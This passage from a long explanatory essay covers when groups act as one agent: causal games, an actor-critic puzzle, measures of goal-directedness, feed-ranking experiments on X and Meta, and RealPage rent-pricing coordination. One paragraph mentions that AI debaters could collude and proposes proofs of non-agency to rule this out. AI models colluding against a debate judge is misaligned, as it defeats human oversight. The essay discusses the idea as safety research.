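The methods above can assess a group only if someone has already decided to treat it as one system. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when that decision is justified. They start from a causal game, a diagram of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player wants. In their version, an experimenter can also change the rule that determines each variable. If every player chooses the best response to what the others do, a solution is a Nash equilibrium, and a game may have several. For example, if two people want to spend an evening together but one prefers opera and the other football, one solution is for both to go to the opera and another is for both to go to the football. In a third, each goes to their own favourite with probability two-thirds.

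Causal abstraction is a way of checking whether a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. It needs two translations. One turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as a list of every rider's location into the number of riders in the centre. The other turns changes to the detailed system into changes to the simple model. The simple model is valid if an observer gets the same result either way: by changing the detailed system and translating the outcome, or by translating the change and solving the simple model. In symbols, for every change *y* that has a translation,

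P(τ(*V*) after *y*) = P(*V*\* after ω(*y*)),

where *V* stands for the detailed variables, *V*\* for the simple ones, τ for the translation of outcomes and ω for the translation of changes. A group then acts as one agent if a valid simple model has, in the group's place, a single player who responds rationally to some objective.

The thousand riders pass this test for changes in pay. The detailed model has a thousand players who consider only their own earnings, and the simple one has a single player who chooses *x*, the number of riders in the centre, to maximise *F*. When pay in the outer district rises to €9, both models predict about 727 riders in the centre, and they also agree at other rates of pay.

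This single player and a riders' cooperative would want different things. A cooperative that cared about the riders' total earnings would have no reason to prefer 727 to 500, because those earnings don't depend on how the riders spread out.

People can also share a goal completely and still fail the test. In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each get 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if they choose differently. The players could be two riders who pool their earnings and choose between waiting at the station (option 0) and at the harbour (option 1). If both wait at the station, neither can gain by moving alone, so they may stay there indefinitely. A single agent controlling both would send them to the harbour. The one-agent model is therefore not valid, because it has only one solution while the game has two.

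The riders' shared payoff is a potential, so this example also shows that a crowd with a potential doesn't necessarily act as one agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would give the wrong answer here. In their example of a human and a robot with the same goal, it merges the two into one agent, which they acknowledge is a mistake.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that the pair does become one agent if each player assumes that the other will respond as well as possible. A coordinator could have the same effect. If an app tells both riders to go to the harbour, and each expects the other to follow its advice, they will both go. The message alone would have turned them into one agent, because the riders and their goal would be the same as before.

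The criterion applies to groups that have settled into an equilibrium. It can't describe a group that is still learning or that keeps repeating the same cycle of behavior, as when a new rider follows an experienced one from restaurant to restaurant.

### The actor and the critic

Kenton and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a puzzle about the actor-critic program. A reasonable-looking diagram of the program treats only the critic as an agent. The standard analysis of that diagram implies that the program has no incentive to influence its surroundings or its reward, but in practice it clearly tries to influence both.

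Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action B with probability 0.6. The good state brings a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. The critic, which aims only at accurate predictions, reports

- 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 for A
- 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 for B.

The actor aims only for a high number from the critic, so it picks B. If someone swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic's numbers swap too and the actor switches to A. But if someone swaps the effects while keeping the critic's numbers fixed, the actor still picks B, so the actor on its own isn't pursuing the reward. The critic isn't pursuing it either, because it does equally well when the program earns nothing, as long as it predicted this.

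Kenton and colleagues had suggested, without argument, that a diagram with one reward-maximising agent would describe the program accurately. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that the single agent chooses the same action as the pair, no matter how an experimenter changes the effects of actions on states or of states on rewards. The proof covers one decision between two actions and assumes a critic that predicts perfectly. A critic that is still learning will make mistakes, so the match would be only approximate.

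The courier company could create a similar structure without noticing. It might pay analysts to forecast each district's earnings accurately, while a program sends each rider to the district with the highest forecast. Together, the analysts and the program would behave as if they aimed at high earnings, though neither would have that aim.

### Parts that never adapt

For safety, it would often be more useful to prove that a group is *not* an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a first result of this kind, which they call Proposition 16. It concerns what they call non-trivial agents, whose policies change in at least some circumstances. The proposition rules out a non-trivial agent at the level of the group if three conditions hold:

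- Every part of the group has a fixed policy, which stays the same whatever happens to the other parts or the surroundings.
- The simple model never lumps together different inputs to the group.
- Every change that is possible in the simple model corresponds to some change in the real system.

The proof compares any two circumstances in the simple model. By the third condition, both correspond to real circumstances. The parts have the same policies in both, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. By the second condition, this is still true after translation, so the group's policy is also the same in both circumstances. The group therefore never adapts, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

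The second condition prevents a false alarm. Suppose every rider has a fixed rule of refusing offers when it rains, and an observer's model records offers but not the weather. The riders refuse more offers in a wet month, so the observer might wrongly conclude that the group has changed its policy.

A fixed policy can still be complicated. By this standard, a thousand thermostats don't form an agent, and neither does a group of game-playing programs that engineers trained once and then froze, however well they play. The proposition doesn't apply if the group includes the engineers and they retrain the programs when the game changes. It also doesn't apply to the courier platform, where riders learn from experience and engineers update the software. Either group may or may not be an agent, because the proposition only rules out agency when policies are fixed.

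Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using results like this to check AI debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, and a proof that they can't form a collective agent would help rule out collusion.

### Five countries and three voting rules

Most groups will match a one-agent model only roughly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how good the match is. In their simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility is

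*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is their own country's pollution and *Q* is the total for all five countries. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, up to a point, and dislike the worldwide total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen, and taxes or advocacy can lower *a*.

The simple model replaces each country's citizens with one player, whose utility has the same form but with its own numbers *A*, *B* and *D*. Setting the slope of this utility to zero gives the player's best response:

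*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

The countries use one of three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the median of the citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

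Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences in 1,000 random ways and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the countries' preferences. They then tested the one-agent models on 500 new changes and compared them with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels. The errors below are totals for the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent models | Reduction in error |
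|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The VCG result is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives another formula of the same form, so each country is exactly one agent by construction, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting doesn't guarantee a good match, so the 88.6% is more informative. That figure may partly reflect how alike the citizens are, since their utilities have the same form and their values of *a* all lie between 0.35 and 0.65. A country divided into two hostile camps might be harder to treat as one agent.

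Although a country with a random dictator pursues one citizen's goal with perfect consistency once it has drawn the dictator, the one-agent model does badly because nobody knows in advance whose goal it will be. A courier platform that tested a different cost formula every week would pose the same problem, even if it optimized for each formula perfectly.

The citizens were the same under all three rules, and the changes to their preferences came from the same distribution, so the differences in the match are due to the rules. Someone who knew every citizen's preferences but not the voting rule couldn't tell whether the country would act as one agent.

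### Goals that fit any behaviour

Any behaviour maximises a constant objective. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition of a non-trivial agent solves only part of this problem. It excludes a rock, because a rock never changes its policy, but anything whose policy changes for any reason still counts as maximising a constant objective. An observer therefore has to name an objective that some behaviour would contradict.

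A goal can also be too specific. The goal "give exactly these orders to exactly these riders" fits last year's deliveries perfectly but predicts nothing about this year's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals in terms of the state of the world, leaving out the system's own actions. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method can instead penalise complicated goals by giving less weight to those with longer descriptions.

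Even among sensible goals, different ones can produce the same behaviour. In the pollution model, doubling *A*, *B* and *D* leaves a country's choices unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B*. That ambiguity is harmless, but others are not. A rider who always avoids a certain hill may dislike climbing or may wrongly believe that the road is closed. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) studied an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They show that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial, and that most have several. More data on behaviour alone won't identify the right interpretation, since the observer can always replace an odd goal with an odd belief that explains the same behaviour.

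Means and ends are also hard to tell apart. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it will look at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting a week, but may mistake a means for a final goal. Kenton and colleagues' experiment can distinguish the two by breaking the link between them, provided that someone is able to break it.

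### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the model someone chose for it.

Much of Rajcic and Søgaard's case is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always add another condition, and they see no general way to decide where to stop. The player next to the cliff illustrates the problem, since a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than its real one.

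They also argue that the measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the maze, MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero both for a mouse that is desperate for cheese and for one that is wandering about. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal.

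Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice matters more for groups. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be trying to work out the same thing about it. They argue that models of such mutual influence quickly become too large to compute. This is true in general, but the structure of some groups makes the calculation easy. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 citizens runs in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, and the formula *F* reduces a thousand riders to one variable. The calculation would be much harder if the riders bluffed one another.

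Looking inside a system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that very different weights can serve the same goal, but concede that the choice of classifier may also have contributed to the result. Sorting points into two groups is also a very minimal example of a goal, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger systems.

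The usual reply is that attributing a goal is justified when it helps predict behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues hold this view, and Jørgensen and colleagues apply it to groups. On this view, it is no objection that the result depends on the observer's choice of variables and candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues had already built that dependence into their definition. Once an observer has made these choices and written down a prediction, whether it comes true no longer depends on the observer.

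Rajcic and Søgaard are closer to the other side than their paper's title suggests. They say they are open to using the measures as practical heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them only in suitable settings. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations, although they admit that simulations can become outdated as people find new uses for AI.

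Having a particular decision to make also makes it easier to choose how finely to describe a goal. For example, if the city builds a bridge that puts the outer district five minutes from most riders, "keep the riders' trips short" predicts that deliveries there will recover, while "concentrate trade in the centre" predicts that they won't. If they recover, short trips were the better description. If two descriptions predict the same results for every change the company, the riders or the city could make, it makes no difference to any of the three which one an observer prefers.

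## Social media feeds that steer what users do together

The courier company steers its riders with pay, and the owner of a toll road steers drivers with the toll. A social media company's software decides which posts each user sees, though the company seldom pays users or tells them what to do. In *Platform-Induced Coordination*, Chitiva and Hernández (2026) work out how far a platform could influence what a crowd does solely by choosing the posts its members see.

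### Choosing who reads what

Their main example is an election campaign. Each user leans right or left and writes one post, which usually matches the author's leaning. The platform knows everyone's leaning and decides, before anyone has posted, which users will see which authors. Each user *i* then reads their feed and picks an action *aᵢ*, a number for how active they are on behalf of the right. Their utility is

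*uᵢ* = −(1 − α)[*aᵢ* − (β₁θ + β₂*tᵢ*)]² − α × (average of (*aᵢ* − *aⱼ*)² over all other users *j*).

A user's ideal action is β₁θ + β₂*tᵢ*, where θ is the public mood (the sum of everybody's posts) and *tᵢ* is the user's own leaning. Users lose utility when they depart from this ideal and from what other people do. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much they care about fitting in.

A post is part of the public mood, so it helps readers work out their own ideal action. It is also evidence of its author's leaning, and so of what the author will do, which matters to readers who want to fit in. If half of all users lean right and 80% of posts match their author's leaning, a right-leaning post raises the probability that its author leans right from 50% to 80%.

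Users can also see how many others read each post, and they respond more to widely read posts. With four users and α = 0.4, a post that only its author has seen gets 60% of its full weight in the author's decision, because the others can't react to it and the author doesn't want to stand out. The weight rises to 69% with one other reader, 82% with two, and 100% with all three.

The total of all actions is highest when the platform shows every right-leaning user's post to everybody and hides the posts of left-leaning users. It is lowest when the platform does the opposite, and every other feed produces a total somewhere in between. Take two users of each leaning, count right-leaning users and posts as 1 and left-leaning ones as 0, and set β₁ and β₂ to 1. The formulas then give these expected totals:

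| What the platform shows to everyone | Expected total action |
|---|---|
| Only right-leaning users' posts | 12.18 |
| All posts | 10.00 |
| No posts | 10.00 |
| Only left-leaning users' posts | 7.82 |

With four users, there are 4,096 possible feeds, but they produce only 55 different totals in this example. A platform with a target would choose a feed whose total comes closest to it. An outsider who saw a total of 10 couldn't tell whether the platform was showing users everything or nothing, let alone what its target was.

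Chitiva and Hernández prove that the total depends only on how many readers each post has. Every reader gives a post the same weight, so showing it to one user instead of another doesn't change the total. But it can change polarisation, which they measure as the variance of the users' actions. In another four-user example, the platform gives a left-leaning user's post its first reader. The total falls by the same amount whoever that reader is, but polarisation falls by up to 6.7% if the reader leans right and rises by 13.7% if the reader leans left. A regulator could therefore ask for a less polarising feed without interfering with the platform's target.

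It isn't obvious which feeds a regulator should prefer, though. In one example with six users, showing each side only the other side's posts leaves people further apart (a variance of 0.51) than showing each side only its own (0.43), because people on the same side no longer read the same things. In another example, five users lean right and one leans left. Hiding the left-leaning user's post raises total welfare because the other five gain 0.17 each, while that user loses 0.71.

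The users also jointly maximise a potential, in which each disagreement between two users appears once. It appears twice in the sum of their utilities because both users lose by it, so they put less effort into agreeing than would be best for them as a group. Unlike the toll on Pigou's narrow road, a feed changes only what the users know when they act. It doesn't change the potential, which doesn't include the platform's target.

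These results depend on the assumption that users draw no conclusions from how the platform chose their feed. A user who knew that the platform was spreading only right-leaning users' posts would realise that every author in the feed leans right, whatever the posts said, and would allow for the posts left out. Chitiva and Hernández acknowledge that their equilibrium would then no longer apply, but they defend the assumption by arguing that users of a large platform can't observe its algorithm. That is fair, but long-time users may still have a rough idea of what it favours.

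The model also assumes that people don't write posts to influence others. By contrast, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes feedback loops in which people seek attention and status, and so repeat whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards.

### Predictions that change behaviour

Most feeds predict what each user will click on, watch or share, and give prominence to whatever scores well, rather than aiming at a total. Such a prediction can help make itself true, because people are more likely to watch a video the platform shows them. A traffic forecast can make itself false, when drivers who hear that a road is empty fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the theory of predictions that influence what they predict.

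The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this influence made economic forecasting impossible, because people would react to any authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

Suppose a platform predicts what share of users will watch a video and uses that prediction to decide how to display it. When it predicts a share *p*, a share 0.2 + 0.5*p* watch. If the platform starts with a prediction of 0.2, then 30% of users watch. It retrains its model and predicts 0.3, and 35% watch. Each round halves the prediction's distance from 0.4, where it settles because 40% of users then watch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a prediction performatively stable. Retraining on the data that result from it leaves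 it unchanged. Retraining doesn't always settle like this, but it does under certain mathematical conditions, including that people respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

A stable prediction can be less accurate than another prediction the platform could make. Let the error for each user be the squared difference between the prediction and what the user does, with 1 for watching and 0 for not watching. At the stable point, the average error is 0.24. If the platform instead predicted 0 and buried the video, only 20% of users would watch, and the average error would fall to 0.20, because people are easier to predict when most of them do the same thing. Predicting 0 lowers the error only because it changes what people do. On the data that the platform collected at the stable point, the same prediction would have an error of 0.40.

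Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (fitting a model to how people behave now) from steering (moving people towards behaviour that suits the platform better). In the example, simple retraining gives the video twice the audience it would have if the platform buried it, although nobody intended this. The platform could discover that burying the video reduces the error only by experimenting or modelling how users respond. Automated experiments could reveal this without anyone at the company noticing.

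*Performative Power* (2022) proposes measuring a platform's power to steer users by the largest average change it could cause in their behaviour. In the video example, a platform at the stable point could raise viewing from 40% to 70% by predicting 1, so its power is at least 30 percentage points. A firm with no such power can do no better than learn from the data it has. In a simple model, power is greatest for a monopoly and falls to zero once two firms offer perfect substitutes. Social networks are rarely perfect substitutes, because people want to be where their friends are. An experiment that tests only one change to a feed gives a lower bound on the platform's power, because another change might have a larger effect.

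### Experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report such an experiment, which they ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

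| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching on moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary between people). Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how much more warmly they felt about their own party than about the other (their affective polarisation).

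To find out why, the researchers compared the posts that participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear there, and posts by news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. As a result, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. This would explain why switching the algorithm off has so little effect, since people keep following the accounts it led them to.

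The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality. The switch-on results also come from only about 1,200 people.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil language. Over three months, the switch did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two companion experiments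 reduced reshared content and content from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023).

The chronological-feed experiment on Meta's platforms only switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it. On X, switching the algorithm off had no political effect either, so the Meta result doesn't show that Meta's algorithms never influenced anyone. The X result doesn't show that they did, though, because it comes from a different platform and year.

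All of these experiments changed some individuals' feeds and left everyone else's the same, so they miss effects that arise only when a whole crowd gets a new feed, such as changes in what people choose to post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that many publishers say they are sensitive to ranking in ways that such experiments don't capture. Chitiva and Hernández's model contains another such effect, because people in it give more weight to a post that others are reading too. In the four-user example, showing a right-leaning user's post to one reader raises the expected total by 0.25, while showing it to all three raises the total by 1.09. Testing one reader at a time and multiplying by three would give an estimate of only 0.75.

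### Whether the owner intended the effect

Chitiva and Hernández gave the platform in their model a target, but a real platform's effect on its users may have nothing to do with what the owner wanted. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by how likely users were to engage with them in any of ten ways, such as replying or staying on a tweet for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied what this kind of ranking selects. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet in random order.

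Compared with the chronological tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it seems to have catered to users' behavior rather than their stated preferences.

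Anger wasn't one of the ten kinds of engagement, so the algorithm could be promoting angry tweets as a by-product of ranking by engagement. By the adaptation test, this is a by-product if the algorithm stops promoting them once they stop attracting replies.

An algorithm that followed users' stated wishes would also have side effects. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user said they wanted to see more like them. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common. This might change if the algorithm had more than twenty tweets to choose from.

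The conservative tilt on X is harder to interpret because its owner, Elon Musk, has well-known political views. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results may depend on his preferences. But they also point out that an earlier study found the algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Musk bought the company, and their experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, so conservative posts may have done well simply because they attracted engagement.

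Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing conservative and liberal posts for which the algorithm predicts the same engagement. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, engagement alone couldn't explain the tilt. Researchers would need the platform's internal predictions to make this comparison, and they would still have to find out whether anyone had introduced the remaining tilt on purpose.

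Owners who want to change something as broad as public opinion or well-being may find it difficult. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* includes evidence from several platforms that most ranking changes hardly affect how satisfied people say they are. In 2018, for example, Facebook tested a major ranking change that increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by just 0.5%. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was much harder.

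The goal of a feed's ranking is clear when researchers design it themselves. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension intercepted posts bound for people's X feeds and sent them to the researchers' server, which scored and reordered them. Moving hostile partisan posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party, even though the platform and its users stayed the same. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a similar extension to test five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit, and 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week. A coordinator with a different objective can therefore rerank a platform's feed without the owner's help.

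### Whether the users share a goal

People whose opinions shift in the same direction do not necessarily share a goal. In the experiment on X, the shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The users who kept following conservative activists may each have enjoyed the posts, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were coordinating.

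A better sign of a shared goal would be users adjusting to one another when something blocked their way. If X hid the activists' posts, some followers might look for them on another site, but each could be doing so out of their own interest. Dividing up the work of reposting the hidden material, or organising to change what the recommender shows, would be stronger evidence that they shared a goal.

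Chitiva and Hernández's users come closer to having a common aim, because each wants to act like the others. But none of them cares about the total, and by the adaptation test the target for that total is the platform's goal, not theirs. If the platform lowered the target from 12 to 8, it would change the feed and the users' total would fall, even though what they wanted had not changed. If the users became keener to fit in, the platform would rearrange the feed to keep the total near the target, while the users would do nothing to keep it there.

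## Pricing software that recommends rents to competing landlords

The Texas company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. If the software made these rivals act as one optimiser, they would charge the rents a single owner of all their buildings would choose. Economists have data on rents and vacancies for thousands of buildings, so they can check this much more directly than anyone can check what the users of a social media feed are jointly pursuing.

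### From lease data to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes three RealPage programs. Two of them, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), work in much the same way. Before a legal settlement restricted them, the steps in AIRM were roughly these:

1. The software pulled data from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and much of it was confidential information from competing landlords.
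2. Statistical models estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat and how likely a current tenant was to renew.
3. The software combined these forecasts with an estimate of how strongly tenants react to rent, and calculated a rent for each floor plan. Special rules ("guardrails") could override the result, and the department alleged that they tended to push rents up.
4. The landlord accepted the recommendation or changed it.

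The third program, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relies on data that landlords type in themselves. RealPage bought it from its main competitor in December 2017 and kept running it separately.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes a YieldStar dashboard that offers the manager two choices, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates". Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations. RealPage stresses that managers are free to ignore the recommendations. But according to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, the government's complaint alleged that AIRM users who rejected a recommendation had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan, and that RealPage urged users to turn on automatic acceptance.

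Outsiders could not tell what goal the software was designed to pursue. Its calculation might have used how tenants react when one building raises its rent, or how they react when every building using the software does so at once. Tenants react much less in the second case because they have fewer cheap alternatives.

### Two buildings on one street

Suppose two apartment buildings face each other. Let *p* be a building's monthly rent in hundreds of dollars and *q* the number of flats it lets, in tens. Running a flat costs nothing, and

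*q* = 10 − 2*p* + (the other building's rent).

A landlord who adds $100 to the rent loses 20 tenants, and 10 of them move across the street.

If each landlord maximises their own profit, *p* × *q*, the best response to a rival who charges *r* is (10 + *r*)/4. Both play a best response when *p* = 10/3, a rent of $333. Each then lets about 67 flats and earns about $22,200. Someone who owned both buildings would still collect rent from a tenant who moved from one to the other. At equal rents, *q* is 10 − *p* for each building, and *p*(10 − *p*) is highest at *p* = 5. The owner would therefore raise the rent to $500, let 50 flats in each building and earn $25,000 from each.

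Even the competing landlords have an as-if objective. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rents, it is

10*p*₁ + 10*p*₂ − 2*p*₁² − 2*p*₂² + *p*₁*p*₂,

and their joint profit is the same expression with 2*p*₁*p*₂ at the end. So it is no discovery that RealPage's customers jointly maximise something. What economists want to know is whether they maximise the first function or the second.

Unlike two riders who pool their earnings and follow an app to the harbour, a landlord can gain by ignoring a recommended rent of $500. If a rival charges $500, the landlord earns the most by charging $375, which fills 75 flats and brings in $28,125, while the rival's earnings drop to $18,750. Something has to stop landlords from undercutting one another, and the trouble of overriding the software may be part of it. Landlords may also not know how many tenants they would gain, since they pay the software to work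 that out.

### Rents and vacancies from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim collected data on annual rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, the data covered about 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million units. They used archived conference surveys, press releases and social media profiles to work out which management companies had pricing software and when each started using it. By 2019, companies using the software managed about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the units.

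The software could affect rents in two ways. One is responsive pricing. When demand changes, the software adjusts rents quickly, while landlords without it may take months to notice. Its users should then charge less than other landlords and fill more flats in a recession, and charge more and fill fewer in a boom. The other is coordination, which should give users higher rents and more vacancies in both recessions and booms.

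During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged lower rents and had fewer vacancies than comparable non-users. This is strong evidence for responsive pricing. In the recovery, users charged more and had more vacancies, but both explanations predict that.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Responsive pricing alone can't produce this combination, because it moves rents and occupancy in the same direction as more landlords adopt the software. Stronger local demand doesn't explain it either, since that should have raised occupancy. Higher costs could explain it if they rose in the neighbourhoods where the software spread.

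### The conduct test

High costs can raise rents even when landlords aren't coordinating, which makes it harder to infer coordination from rents. If each flat on the street cost $250 a month to run, the two landlords would charge $500 even if they competed as hard as they could.

An economist can tell the two explanations apart by comparing towns where competition differs. Suppose two similar buildings in another town are too far apart to compete for tenants, so that *q* = 10 − 2*p* for each, and both charge $250. That is the most profitable rent for each building if running a flat costs nothing. To explain the rents in both towns by competition, the economist would have to assume that a flat costs $250 a month to run when there is a rival across the street and nothing when there isn't. Joint profit explains the rents in both towns without assuming that costs differ in this way.

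A conduct test uses this reasoning to test statistically whether firms' prices are better explained by each firm maximizing its own profit or by the firms maximizing their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim first estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019. When a typical building raised its rent by 1%, it lost about 3.3% of its tenants. When all the buildings in the data did so, they lost only about 1.3%, so landlords could gain a good deal by raising rents together.

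They then assumed that each landlord who uses the software maximises

own profit + τ × (profits of other landlords with the same software).

At τ = 0 everyone competes, and at τ = 1 the users price like a single owner. On the street with two buildings, the rent in hundreds of dollars would be 10/(3 − τ), so even τ = 0.5 would raise it from $333 to $400. For each value of τ, Calder-Wang and Kim calculated what the landlords' costs must have been. They then checked whether these costs varied with things that should affect what a landlord can charge but not the cost of running a building, such as how similar the competing buildings are.

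For the years before the merger, the test favoured a model in which landlords using the same program maximised their joint profit over one in which each maximised its own. The statistic was 2.93 for YieldStar users and 2.67 for LRO users, and anything above 1.96 is significant at the usual level. The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. For all of RealPage's customers together in 2018 and 2019, the statistic for full coordination was 1.48, which is not significant, although the data favoured partial coordination over none. This is about what one would expect, because the two programs still ran separately in those years.

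Common ownership doesn't seem to explain the result. A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. In the ten cities, the index was below 80 for building owners, but for pricing software it approached 3,000 in Seattle. The result also held when Calder-Wang and Kim treated buildings with the same management company as having the same owner.

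Landlords using either program wanted profit and often competed for the same tenants. If they had colluded on their own, they would have had little reason to coordinate only with users of the same program. This suggests that the software, or something that came with it, linked them. RealPage's user meetings may have been that link, because the Justice Department alleged that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies there, and the two programs had separate meetings. The lack of coordination between the two groups is less certain than the coordination within each, since a test can miss a weak effect.

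### Estimates of $25, $53 and $70

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 joint pricing added an average of $25 per unit per month to what the same landlords would have charged if each had maximised their own profit. They apply this to about 4.2 million units nationwide. That gives $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives the annual figure as $1.5 billion.

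In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim gave the cost as $53. The paper also gives that figure, as an estimate of what joint pricing would add if the merged company coordinated the users of both programs. A bigger group of coordinating landlords leaves tenants with fewer alternatives, so the most profitable rent for the group is higher. But the conduct test didn't find full coordination across the merged company, so $25 is the better estimate of the actual cost by 2019.

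The Council of Economic Advisers arrived at $70 a month in 2024.

| Estimate | Who coordinates | Data |
|---|---|---|
| $25 (Calder-Wang and Kim's paper) | YieldStar users with each other, and LRO users with each other | Individual buildings, 2019 |
| $53 (Calder-Wang and Kim's slides) | All RealPage customers | Individual buildings, 2019 |
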